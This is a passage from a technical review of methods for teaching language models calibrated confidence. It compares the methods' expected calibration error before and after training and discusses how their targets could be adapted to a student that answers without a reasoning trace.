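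The predictor can only be as well calibrated as agreement itself. If C is the predicted confidence and R is correctness, then

|E[R | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[R − S | C]|.

More data can shrink the first term on the right, but not the second, which is large when a model repeats the same mistake. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on the other questions. On those other questions, the agreement among 100 samples was also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.144.

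*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) also derives its target from agreement but trains the model itself. It uses every response to teach confidence but only the more confident ones to improve the model's answers, so, like CalibSFT, it can teach low confidence without training the model to repeat doubtful answers.

### The methods compared

The table shows ECE before and after for each method's main comparison. The "before" figure is from SDFT for CaOPD, ordinary reinforcement learning for RLCR, and the model's own stated confidence for Probe-SD and the separate predictor.

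| Method | Source of the target | Answer key | Student still reasons | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, unfamiliar questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaOPD (Qwen, tool use) | Student's success rate | Needed | Yes | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.599 → 0.358 | +3.0 |
| RLCR (HotpotQA) | Reward for each answer and score | Needed | Yes | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | −0.9 |
| Probe-SD (Qwen3-14B) | Probe on the model's activations | Needed for the probe | Yes | 0.178 → 0.024 | 0.542 → 0.113 | +2.0 |
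| Uncertainty Distillation | Share of samples, corrected | Needed | Yes, except the T5 models | Not reported | Not reported | −0.9 to −8.1 |
| Separate predictor | Agreement between two answers | Not needed | Yes | 0.268 → 0.083 | 0.236 → 0.110 | None |

The figures for unfamiliar questions are not a fair comparison of CaOPD and Probe-SD, because CaOPD had to transfer much further, from choosing software tools to chemistry, while Probe-SD moved from one set of factual questions to others.

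### Adapting the targets to a student without a trace

Direct answers are so short that a developer could measure the student's success rate with far more attempts than CaOPD's eight. However, the success rate is measured per question, so every answer to a question gets the same score. If a student answers Denmark 70% of the time, Sweden 20% and Norway 10%, and Denmark is right, CaOPD would train it to state 70% after any of the three. These scores would be calibrated on average, but a user who got "Norway" could not tell from the score that the answer was less likely to be right. Uncertainty Distillation would give "Norway" a lower score than "Denmark" if rare answers are less often right. This difference matters less if the software always picks the student's most probable answer.

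A probe for this student would have to read the student's own activations and be trained on its direct answers. A probe that reads the teacher's activations after a trace predicts whether the teacher will be right, so its scores would make a weaker student overconfident. Losing the trace may matter little on factual questions, since averaging the probe's scores over all the traces for a question worked at least as well as scoring each trace separately. It could matter more in mathematics, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used probes and found little signal before the answer.

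Zollo and colleagues' method would need a larger change. For a direct-answer student, agreement between its own answers would add little information beyond its token probabilities. Comparing the student's answer with one from the reasoning teacher would be more useful. The predictor would then learn how often the teacher reaches the student's answer, still without an answer key. In the original elephant example, the teacher reaches "Denmark" 70% of the time, so the predictor would learn 70% for that answer even if the student gave it a probability of 99%.

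Zhang and colleagues tested a version of CaOPD that replaces the success rate with the student's rate of agreement with its teacher. ECE rose only from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. But that teacher had a correct demonstration in its prompt, so its answers were close to an answer key. A reasoning teacher sees only the question, and whenever it makes the same mistake as the student, their agreement would raise the student's confidence in a wrong answer.
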